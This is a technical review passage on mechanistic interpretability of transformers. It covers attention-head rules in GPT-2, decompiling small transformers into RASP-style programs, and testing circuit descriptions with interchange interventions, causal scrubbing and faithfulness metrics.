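An absence rule describes a feature that something else in the text switches off or weakens. Another first-layer feature is active on "com" at the end of a web address, which fits the rule "[://] … [com] → u". But if the address contains "twitter", the activation falls. The scores show why:

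| Key | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

The value score of "twitter" is barely negative, so nearly all of its effect must come from taking attention away from "://". Suppose every active feature has an activation of 1, and "://" gets 90 percent of the attention when "twitter" is absent. When "twitter" is present, suppose it gets 60 percent and "://" gets 30 percent. Adding "twitter" then lowers the sum inside σ from 0.107 to 0.032, and only 0.004 of that drop comes from its negative value score.

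Counting rules arise when several tokens share the attention. If one pattern promotes u, another suppresses it equally strongly, and each occurrence gets the same share of attention, their combined effect on u is positive only when the first pattern occurs more often. A head can also count a single word by dividing its attention between that word and the start of the text. If the start has four times the weight of one occurrence, n occurrences get n/(n + 4) of the attention, so one occurrence gets 20 percent and four get 50 percent.

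Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that seems to count the word "games". Its activation is 0.79 in a text with four occurrences, 0.63 in one with three, and 0.58 and 0.51 in two texts with two each. They present only a few such cases. The trend is suggestive, but the texts differ in other ways. A cleaner test would vary the number of occurrences within one text.

### How well the rules fit GPT-2 small

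To evaluate the skip-gram rules, Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 output features from each head and collected their activations on 50,000 sequences of 64 tokens. For each feature they used the 100 text beginnings with the highest activations as positive examples and 100 random ones with zero activation as negative examples (the appendix gives 150 of each). They predicted that the feature was active on an example if any rule on its list applied.

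The paper concludes that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most of the features well, but it sets no threshold for "well". The gradient-based ranking found more of the cases where a feature was active, and did so with fewer rules, but it also produced more false alarms. In later layers, the rules fitted worse and the features needed more of them.

Friedman and colleagues report precision, which is the share of "active" predictions that are right, recall, which is the share of active cases that the rules find, and F1, which combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). As a baseline, a rule that always predicted "active" would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67 on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Their chart of F1 by layer goes up to a little over 0.8, so even the best layers' scores can't be far above this baseline. Friedman and colleagues also acknowledge that the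 negative examples are easy. A random text seldom resembles the positive examples closely enough to cause a false alarm, so the test is a weak check on whether the rules are too broad.

### Why examples don't reveal absence rules

Labelling a feature from the texts that activate it most can't reveal an absence rule. The top examples for the web-address feature would contain addresses without "twitter", but they would also lack thousands of other words, so nothing would single out "twitter". Random texts on which the feature is inactive don't help much either, because most contain no web address, which already explains the inactivity. One would need texts that contain both "://" and "com" but activate the feature only weakly. The weights show which word to add to get such a text.

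Descriptions based on observed attention have the same limitation. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python programs that imitate attention patterns. The programs' mean overlap with the original patterns was 69 percent for GPT-2's heads and 79 percent for those of a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers then tested the programs by substituting them for the heads.

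To find absence rules, Friedman and colleagues took only the top pair of k and q for each output feature. They then looked for a distractor, which is another feature k′ that has a higher attention score with q than k does and a negative value score. They report three different figures for the share of features that have a distractor.

| Place in the paper | Share | What it seems to count |
|---|---|---|
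| Abstract | Over a fourth | All features in the first layer |
| Introduction | Over a third | First-layer features with a skip-gram rule |
| Results | A majority | Features with a skip-gram rule, across layers |

The paper doesn't define the denominators, but this is the natural reading of its wording, and it makes the shares compatible. For instance, if 80 percent of first-layer features had a skip-gram rule, 35 percent of those would be 28 percent of all features. The majority in the results also fits this reading, because distractors become more common in later layers.

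All these shares describe the weights, and a distractor found there may rarely matter in actual text. Only 5 to 25 percent of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and those examples had lower activations on average. The check could also miss some absence rules. For example, if the value score in the calculation for "twitter" had been +0.007 instead of −0.007, the sum would have been 0.040, still far below 0.107, but the check would not have counted the feature as a distractor.

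Friedman and colleagues also tested the effect by changing the text. For features in the first layer, they found the token that most strongly activates the distractor and put one or more copies of it in front of texts that matched the skip-gram rule. The average activation of the output feature fell as they added copies. This is better evidence than the comparison of natural texts, which can differ in many ways. But any added token takes some attention and shifts the positions of the others. They report no comparison with unrelated tokens, so some of the drop may be unrelated to the distractor.

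### Interacting features and MLP layers

A rule that names one feature at each position leaves out most of the sum in the attention formula. If ten features are active at each of two positions, 100 pairs contribute to the score between them. Friedman and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which "If" and "then" have a positive attention score, but features for their positions have a negative one when the words are far apart. Whether the rule applies would then depend on how the scores of the pairs add up.

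The method also assumes that the same input feature attracts the attention and promotes the output. For example, if an output feature is active whenever the previous word is an adjective, position features would determine where the head attends, and adjective features would have the high value scores. Neither group would score high on both, so multiplying the two scores could rank all the important pairs low.

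MLP layers are a bigger obstacle. Elhage and colleagues point out that these layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and that their nonlinearity prevents multiplying matrices through them. In a model without MLP layers, one could describe a later head in terms of the rules for earlier heads, with patterns such as "[a] … [b] … [c] → d" that get longer with each layer. Doing this in GPT-2 requires ignoring the MLP layers, and the result is only approximate.

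### Describing the features themselves

Understanding a rule requires understanding the features in it. In the first layer, Friedman and colleagues could identify input features by their tokens, but they had no formal description of the output features. A rule of the form "[If] … [then] → u" specifies when u is active, but not how u affects the prediction of the next word.

Two groups have tried to describe features from the weights. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for MLP layers. A transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. The influence of an earlier feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector, and this dot product depends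 only on the weights. Its method, WeightLens, works through the layers in order.

1. It compares a feature's encoder vector with the embeddings of all tokens, and keeps those with exceptionally high scores as candidates.
2. It finds earlier features with exceptionally strong connections to this one and adds their tokens to the candidates.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token alone and keeps the tokens that activate the feature.

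The second step is necessary for some features. For example, a feature in layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-2B is active on the word "all", but the tokens closest to its encoder vector are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. The feature does have a very strong connection to one in layer 18 whose closest tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL".

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the descriptions of about 250 features per layer with two sets that language models had written from top examples. Another language model helped to score the descriptions from 0 to 1. The results below are averages over the ten layers of Gemma-2-2B for which the paper reports scores.

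| Measure | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity: texts written from the description activate the feature | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness: the feature is more active on matching texts | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity: the feature is active only on matching texts | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness: changing the feature shifts the output as described | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

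The tokens that WeightLens lists for a feature usually do activate it, but the low purity suggests that the lists are often incomplete. For a feature that is active on Python plotting code, the method kept the token "receptor", which does activate the feature, but dropped "plots" because that word activates it only in context. All three methods have low faithfulness scores, which here concern effects on the output rather than matching steps. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low scores to redundancy, since changing one transcoder feature rarely has much effect.

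Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, got clearer evidence about outputs. They multiplied the decoder vectors of sparse autoencoder features by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the ten most promoted tokens formed a coherent group. About 24 percent of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26 percent in Gemma-2-9B passed, though these shares depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer. They also removed individual features in Gemma-2-9B and a Llama model. In 88 to 100 percent of comparisons, depending on the layer and model, removing a feature that had passed changed the logit of its top token more than removing a similar feature that had failed.

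A feature with no validated tokens may still have a specific function. Liu and Deng also multiply decoder vectors by the query and key matrices of the next layer, and note that a feature can direct attention without corresponding to any recognisable token. A list of tokens can't describe such a feature, or one that depends on context. WeightLens found validated tokens for 58.8 percent of features in GPT-2, 32.7 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. In the Gemma and Llama models, the share was lowest in the middle layers, and in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B most features were active only in very specific contexts.

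## Turning a trained transformer into a program

Researchers can sometimes go beyond rules for single heads and write a whole transformer as a program, if the transformer is small and trained on a single task such as copying or sorting. This requires a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer.

### RASP and its compiler

The usual language is RASP, from *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021). A RASP program works on sequences as long as the input and has three main operations.

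- An elementwise operation changes each position separately, as an MLP layer does. For the input "hey", the built-in sequence of positions is 0, 1, 2, and adding 1 to it gives 1, 2, 3.
- Select compares every pair of positions and returns a table of true and false entries, which corresponds to an attention pattern.
- Aggregate averages the selected values in each row of such a table, as an attention head does.

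A RASP program can reverse "hey" by selecting position 2 − i for each position i and aggregating the selected tokens. Only one token is selected for each position, so the result is "yeh". To find the share of "a" in "banana", a program writes 1 for every "a" and 0 for every other letter, then selects all positions and aggregates the values, which gives their average, 0.5. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

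*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into weights.

1. It lists the program's operations and which of them need the results of others.
2. It works out all the values that each variable can take.
3. It translates each elementwise operation into a small MLP, and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that every part comes after the ones it depends on.
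5. It reserves separate directions in the residual stream for each variable.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

For example, one program computes the share of "x" among the tokens so far, which is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 for the input "xacx". The compiled network has a stream of 14 numbers, of which twelve hold the input, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the answer.

Compiled networks are useful for testing interpretability methods because the program each one implements is known. They are also much tidier than trained networks, since their variables never share a direction and they have no layer norm, the rescaling step that trained transformers apply to the stream. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to reverse the compilation, and more than 70 percent of the programs it produced were equivalent to the originals.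 That result does not carry over to networks whose weights come from ordinary training.

### Readable by design, and MIPS

One way to turn a trained transformer into a program is to constrain it before training. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes a 2023 example called Transformer Programs, which are transformers with discrete internal values. They can be trained by gradient descent and converted directly into readable code. The code doesn't show how an unconstrained network trained on the same task works.

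*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a system that turns recurrent networks into Python programs. MIPS trains the simplest network it can find for a task and simplifies the weights. It then groups the hidden states into clusters labelled with whole numbers, which gives a finite-state machine. Finally, it searches for short formulas that reproduce the machine's transitions.

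MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, which wrote code from descriptions of the tasks, solved 30, including 11 that MIPS missed. Neither solved the remaining 19. Recurrent networks can learn all 62 tasks, which suggests that most of MIPS's 30 failures arose after training. The extraction works only if the hidden states form clean clusters and the transitions fit a short formula, and a network can solve its task without meeting either condition.

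### An exact but enormous program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) decompile transformers that were neither constrained nor compiled from programs. The networks are small GPT-2-style models with one to four layers. They are decompiled into D-RASP, which differs from RASP mainly in using graded selections. Its select operation scores every pair of positions, and its aggregate operation turns the scores into fractions with a softmax, as attention does in a transformer.

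The translation assumes that some choice of constants can replace the divisors in layer norm and leave the network's outputs almost unchanged. Layer norm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so it turns both (3, 1) and (6, 2) into (1, −1). Because the divisor depends on the input, the step is not linear, and one can't split its output into separate contributions. Huang and colleagues replace the divisor with a constant. With a constant of 1, the same two vectors become (1, −1) and (2, −2).

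Given this assumption, the rest is matrix multiplication. At position i, the stream starts as E tᵢ + P pᵢ, where tᵢ and pᵢ are lists of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token and the position, and E and P are the embedding matrices. The attention score between positions i and j is

(E tᵢ + P pᵢ)ᵀ Qᵀ K (E tⱼ + P pⱼ)

which multiplies out to four terms. Each is a table of scores, for token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position, and each becomes one select line. Two aggregate lines then average the tokens and the positions separately. An elementwise line stands for the MLP layer, and "project" lines give the effect of each variable on the next-token scores. A network with one layer and one head becomes a program of 13 lines.

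If the layer norms are exactly linear, the program's outputs are identical to the network's. But the program grows exponentially with depth, because it keeps a separate variable for every path through the network. With four heads per layer, each layer adds four averaged copies of every variable. If each variable also gets its own MLP operation, the total doubles, so the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 2,000 after three layers. In the fourth layer, each head needs a select line for each of the 4 million pairs of variables. The whole program would have 16,201,616 lines, which Huang and colleagues calculate from a formula without writing the program out.

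### Cutting it down

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues remove connections and check whether the outputs change. Every connection gets an adjustable gate, and a closed gate replaces the signal with a constant vector. Training sets the gates and constants to minimise

(difference from the original outputs) + λ · (number of connections kept)

where a larger λ gives a shorter program and a worse match. They start with connections between whole heads and MLP layers. Only the survivors get split into paths, and then into individual select tables, so the millions of lines never have to exist at once.

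They then try to replace what is left with entries from a library of simple operations, called primitives. The primitives for select tables include "same token" and "previous position", and those for MLP layers include leaving the input unchanged and keeping only its largest entry. They keep a replacement if the program still matches the network closely enough. If nothing in the library fits a table, they train the table towards a few whole-number entries, and a person has to interpret the result from a plot.

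A program matches the network on an input only if both make the same prediction at every position that counts in training. Huang and colleagues call a decompilation successful if some program matches the network on at least 90 percent of random inputs of up to 150 tokens. They select the shortest such program.

The 16-million-line program belongs to a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string. Pruning reduces it to three lines. One line averages all the tokens to get each letter's share of the string, another uses these shares as scores, and the third turns the scores into a prediction. A one-layer network for the same task starts with a 56-line program and ends up with one equivalent to the three-line program.

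### Copying a string

One network learned to copy strings in which no token occurs twice. Its program is an induction head. Each position stores the token before it, and the head finds the position where this stored token matches the current token, then retrieves the token at that position. Here is how it copies 14, 23, 6, where BOS marks the beginning, SEP separates the string from its copy, and EOS marks the end.

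| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | BOS | 14 | 23 | 6 | SEP | 14 | 23 | 6 |
| Stored previous token | – | BOS | 14 | 23 | 6 | SEP | 14 | 23 |
| Retrieved token | | | | | 14 | 23 | 6 | SEP |
| Output | | | | | 14 | 23 | 6 | EOS |

At position 6, the current token is 14. Position 3 stores 14, so the program retrieves 23. Position 7 also stores 14, but the program can't read later positions. At SEP, a special rule retrieves the first token of the string. At position 8, the program retrieves SEP, so no number gets a high score, and a constant bias towards EOS ends the copy.

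The program covers strings of every length, whereas a circuit diagram would need a separate connection for each possible position of the match. The program also shows why the tokens have to be unique. In the string 14, 23, 14, 6, two positions store 14, and the program would retrieve an equal mixture of 23 and 6.

### Keeping track of brackets

Another network reads strings of opening brackets, "a", and closing brackets, "b", nested at most four deep. At each position it has to output every symbol that may come next. Its program averages all the tokens so far with equal weights, applies one elementwise operation to the shares, and outputs the result. BOS occurs exactly once, so its share serves as a unit of measurement. The rules are

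- "a" may follow if share(a) − share(b) < 4 · share(BOS),
- "b" may follow if share(a) > share(b),
- the string may end if the two shares are equal.

| Text so far | Share of BOS | Share of a | Share of b | May come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS a b | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | a, EOS |
| BOS a a b | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | a, b |
| BOS a a a a | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | b |

The averaging step comes directly from the pruned network, but Huang and colleagues inferred the three rules from the elementwise operation's outputs on sample inputs, because no primitive fitted that operation. The program's accuracy was also measured only on valid strings. The rules would let a string end after "b a", which is not validly nested, because the shares are equal. Long strings are also a problem because the MLP layer has to detect very small differences in the shares. In a string of 150 brackets, one bracket more or fewer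 changes a share by less than 0.007.

### Short programs and longer inputs

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. A network length-generalises if it stays accurate on the longer inputs. Huang and colleagues expected to succeed only with such networks. They based this expectation on *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023), which defined a restricted version of RASP and conjectured that transformers length-generalise on tasks that short programs in that language can solve.

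An earlier paper with the same first author, *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), proves a version of this for an idealised learner. For each n, the learner picks from the transformers that fit the target perfectly on all inputs of length up to n/2. It picks one that nearly minimises a measure of complexity covering depth, number of heads, numerical precision and the size of the weights.

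If a program in C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting, solves the task, the chosen transformer's complexity stays below a fixed limit however large n gets. Only finitely many algorithms fit under that limit, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length. Once n/2 exceeds all those lengths, only correct algorithms are left, so the chosen transformer is also right on inputs between n/2 and n.

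No such program can copy arbitrary strings. In the transformers that the theorem covers, computation on the second half of an input can use only a summary of the first N symbols, and the size of that summary grows like log N, but an exact copy needs all N symbols.

In practice, training uses only a sample of the short inputs and does not minimise this measure of complexity. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. Still, the prediction has held up well in experiments. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports that networks trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate on strings of up to 500 for languages with C-RASP programs, but became less accurate as strings got longer for the other languages.

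The decompilation results mostly follow the same pattern.

| Type of task | Length-generalised | Decompiled | Did not length-generalise | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were copying strings with repeated tokens, deciding whether the number of 1s is even, and binary addition. For each task, Huang and colleagues trained networks with many settings and kept at least the one that generalised best. "Eight out of eight" therefore means that they could decompile at least one network for each task, while many other networks for the same tasks failed.

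### What a failed decompilation means

Huang and colleagues argue that a network that does not length-generalise probably contains no short program, so they attribute a failure to extract one to the network rather than the method. They acknowledge that the method could also miss a program that is there, for example if the layer-norm assumption fails, but consider this uncommon.

Five of the 14 length-generalising languages are hard to reconcile with "uncommon". All five networks were 100 percent accurate at every tested length, and all five failed when the layer norms were made linear. Four of the languages have short programs that are easy to write:

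- For strings without three 0s in a row, mark every position where the last three symbols are 0, and count the marks.
- For brackets nested at most three deep, use the program for four with a 3 in place of the 4.
- For strings of "a" whose length is a multiple of four, check the position relative to the start.
- For repetitions of "abab", alternate the two letters and check the position in the same way.

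The fifth language consists of strings of 0, 1 and 2 in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Huang, Yang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program recognises it for every input length, even with simple information about positions. But a D-RASP program can recognise it up to a fixed length, using one attention step to retrieve the last symbol that isn't a 2. The attention scores rise steeply with position and include a large penalty on every 2.

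Finding a short program for a task doesn't prove that the network uses it. The bracket case is some evidence that it does, though, because the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve but not for three. The depth-three network is the same size as the depth-two network, with one layer, one head and a stream of 16 numbers.

Layer norm may do part of the computation. It turns (0.1, 0) and (0.5, 0) into the same vector, (1, −1), so it can scale a small difference between two shares up to a fixed size. That would help with long strings, where the difference between the shares of "a" and "b" gets small. An algorithm that used this trick could be short and readable, but the translation doesn't include it.

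There is also evidence for the paper's view. Even with the original layer norms in place, most of the networks that had failed still needed many of their connections to reproduce their original outputs, so layer norm can't be the only obstacle to a short program for those networks.

Whether a network can be decompiled also depends on the range of inputs tested. Six networks were almost perfect on inputs up to length 50 but failed on longer ones. When Huang and colleagues required a match only up to length 50, they could decompile three of the six. Those three contained a short program for the lengths they had learned, but it failed the original test, which also required it to match the networks' erratic outputs on longer inputs. Decompilation still failed for the other three, with match accuracies near zero.

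Length generalisation and decompilation don't always coincide. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on each of the eight algorithmic tasks, starting from different random weights. When the task was to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, all ten networks generalised but only seven could be decompiled. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, none generalised but two could be decompiled.

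The library of primitives affects how much of a successful program is readable, but it can't explain the failures, since a program may count as a success without using any primitives. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34 percent of select operations, 30 percent of project operations and 19 percent of MLP operations. The rest are tables and functions that somebody has to interpret. The table in the sorting program, for instance, compares about 150 numbers with each other, so it has more than 20,000 entries.

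### What a 90 percent match leaves out

The 90 percent threshold is stricter than it sounds, because one deviating position makes the whole string count as a mismatch. If deviations were independent across the positions of a 100-position string, matching 90 percent of strings would require agreement at about 99.9 percent of positions.

The simplification can still leave out something systematic. The sorting program sorts 90 percent of lists correctly, while the network sorts at least 97.8 percent correctly in every range of lengths. The network therefore sorts some lists that the program gets wrong, and the simplification removed whatever accounts for the difference.

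The choice of threshold also affects what counts as a success. Huang and colleagues say they chose theirs by common sense. Inserting primitives lowered the match of one majority program from 92 to 80 percent and of one counting program from 94 to 86 percent, although both tasks have another program above 90 percent. At a threshold of 95 percent, the final programs for sorting, counting and copying unique tokens would all fail, and researchers would have to accept longer programs, if any reached that threshold.

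The figures for the copying program are puzzling. The program reportedly copies 100 percent of strings correctly but matches the network on only 94 percent. Yet the network copies at least 99 percent correctly at every length, so the two should agree on at least 99 percent.

Even a perfect match between a program and a network would show only that their outputs agree. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP algorithms that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count. Sun and Toneva built 100 networks from each algorithm, and all 600 were at least 96 percent accurate, so accuracy could not show which algorithm a network used.

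Because decompilation starts from the weights, it can reveal changes in a network's algorithm that would hardly show in its outputs. Huang and colleagues decompiled a network at two equally accurate points in one training run on strings without repeated pairs. The earlier program matches the last two tokens separately and adds the scores. The later one uses an MLP layer to combine three tokens into a single variable.

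But the simplified program is no longer an exact translation. Huang and colleagues fit new constants for the removed connections and the layer norms, refit the MLP layers when they split them, and retrain many of the remaining tables. They accept the program if its outputs match the network's, so it could in principle produce those outputs by different steps. To check this for the copying program, one could change the previous token stored inside the network and see whether the network then retrieves the token that the program predicts.

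## Testing a description by changing the network's insides

Some consequences of the program for copying strings can be tested only by changing the network's insides. While the network copies 14, 23, 6, the position of 23 stores the token 14, and the position of 6 stores the token 23. If these two stored tokens are swapped and the current token is 14, the program finds its match at the position of 6, so the network should output 6 instead of 23. If the network still outputs 23, its steps differ from the program's, even if their outputs agree when nothing is swapped.

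Any description with intermediate steps predicts the effects of changing the network's insides. Testing these predictions requires an algorithm with named variables, a guess about where the network stores each variable, and a change that can be made to both the algorithm and the network. If corresponding changes always have the same effect on both, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

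### One swap by hand

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. They hypothesize that the network first computes S = x + y, stores S at some location L (such as a group of units), and then adds z. They test this with an interchange intervention.

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
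2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at L. If the hypothesis is right, they encode 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite L with the recorded activations.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. S becomes 9 and z is still 3, so the output is 12.

The hypothesis passes if the network also outputs 12. But this pair of inputs can't distinguish it from the hypothesis that L holds y + z, because the network would then compute 1 + 11, which is also 12. The source (4, 5, 1) works better.

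| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 7 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 10 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

With whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs, so every pair can be tested. For larger networks, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps where the network and the algorithm give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls 100 percent accuracy exact abstraction and anything lower approximate abstraction.

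A swap gives stronger evidence than a probe, which is a classifier trained to predict a variable from the activations. A probe can predict x + y from the activations at L even if nothing later in the network uses that sum.

The variable may also be spread over several units, as b was in the maximum network. Distributed alignment search, a later method by Geiger and others, therefore learns a rotation of the activation space, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the swaps succeed while the network's weights stay fixed, so the search could find an alignment that works for the wrong reasons.

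### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests whether the output stays the same when it should, whereas an interchange intervention usually tests whether it changes as predicted. If L depends only on x + y, then replacing its value for (1, 2, 3) with its value for any other input where x + y = 3, such as (3, 0, 7), should leave the output at 6. If L held y + z instead, the output would become 1 + 7 = 8. Researchers also replace activations that supposedly don't matter with activations from random inputs. After making all the replacements that the hypothesis allows, they measure how well the network still performs.

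One part of a network can affect the output along several paths, and its value may matter on one path but not on another. Causal scrubbing therefore draws a separate replacement for each path. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the full test infeasible, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

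A vague hypothesis also passes too easily. If L is assumed to depend on the whole input, the only permitted replacement comes from the same input, so nothing changes. A good score is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis unless it allowed many replacements.

### Four axioms and a 2-SAT transformer

Both methods judge a description by the network's final output. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) argues for also comparing the intermediate states directly. The paper divides the network and the description into matching stages. For each stage, one function translates activations into the description's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. A valid description must satisfy four axioms, each of which may fail on a small share ε of inputs.

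- Prefix equivalence: running the network up to a stage and translating the result gives the same symbols as running the description up to that stage.
- Component equivalence: the same holds for a single stage of the description, starting from the network's own translated state.
- Prefix replaceability: the network's answer stays the same if the description replaces all stages up to a given one.
- Component replaceability: the answer stays the same if the description replaces one stage only.

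The prefix axioms are necessary because errors that are small at each stage can add up.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT, a version of the 3SAT puzzle whose clauses have two conditions instead of three. The network has to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a formula such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)". The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network classified 99.76 percent of test formulas correctly. According to the description, the first layer collects the two conditions of each clause at one position. In the second layer, 34 MLP units check the formula against the 32 possible assignments. The network answers "satisfiable" if any of these units is on.

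The 34 units were described in two ways. In the simpler version, a unit is on if at least one assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which can also express that some assignments turn a unit off. The error rates in the table are the upper ends of 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Error | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| The description gets the on-off state of the 34 units wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
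| The network's answer changes when the description replaces everything up to these units | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple lists predict the units less accurately but preserve the answer better, probably because they solve the task correctly. If the lists together cover all 32 assignments, the simple version decides satisfiability without error, so it can disagree with the network only on the roughly 0.24 percent of formulas that the network gets wrong. A test of outputs alone would have favoured the less faithful description.

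The axioms also leave some choices to the researcher. Palumbo and colleagues used the value 2 when they translated "on" back into an activation, although a unit counts as on above 0.5. Without this amplification, the replacement changed 13.5 percent of answers for the simple lists and 24.9 percent for the trees, so it apparently matters how strongly a unit is active. They also had to decide which states count as equal. The first layer's description matched perfectly on the test formulas if "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" counted as the same clause, but the error was 84.9 percent if they counted as different clauses. Ignoring the order is reasonable here, because the second layer hardly responds to it.

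### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues attribute this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which mainly work in three steps.

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Some induction heads provide the same signal.
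2. At the end of the prompt, inhibition heads pick up this signal and pass it on to the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
3. The name-mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output, replacing the signal from one head to another with its value from a prompt that contained three unrelated names. It also examined the weights by passing names through a name mover head's output-value matrix. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

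In research on circuits, "faithfulness" usually means the degree to which the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour, a narrower meaning than elsewhere. Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation over prompts with three unrelated names, and left the MLP layers in place. They measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The difference averaged 3.56 in the full model and 0.46 less in the circuit, so the circuit recovered 87 percent of it.

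A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. If a model contains two copies of a circuit, and either is enough to produce the answer, a description that includes only one copy still scores 100 percent on faithfulness. To detect such omissions, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. Each removal should affect a complete circuit as it affects the full model.

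Removing all the name movers reduced the model's logit difference by only 5 percent, because backup heads took over. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. Removing random sets of heads, or all heads of one type, then had similar effects on the circuit and the model. But a search for sets whose removal affected the two most differently found some that left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, almost as much as the model's original logit difference. Measuring faithfulness had not revealed such gaps. The logit difference of a smaller circuit without the backup heads was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, even though random removals easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

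The description helped predict errors on new prompts. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time when a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added in the middle, up from 0.7 percent. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 percent, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit.

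### How the score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other reasonable ablations. Depending on the method, the recovered logit difference rose above 100 percent or fell below zero, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Remove connections between parts instead of whole heads | Much higher |
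| Replace activations with those from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Replace activations at all positions, not only those outside the circuit's specified positions | Lower |
| Average over more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Much higher |

The last change is only in the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 and 2, so the circuit recovers 89 percent. But the percentages for the individual prompts are 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Individual scores also varied widely in the real data, so the circuit can match the model on average while matching it poorly on many prompts.

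Wang and colleagues had described specific connections at specific positions, so Miller and colleagues think the best test of the claim is to remove connections at those positions. The median score in that test was well above 100 percent, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did, perhaps because the test had removed parts that work against the answer.

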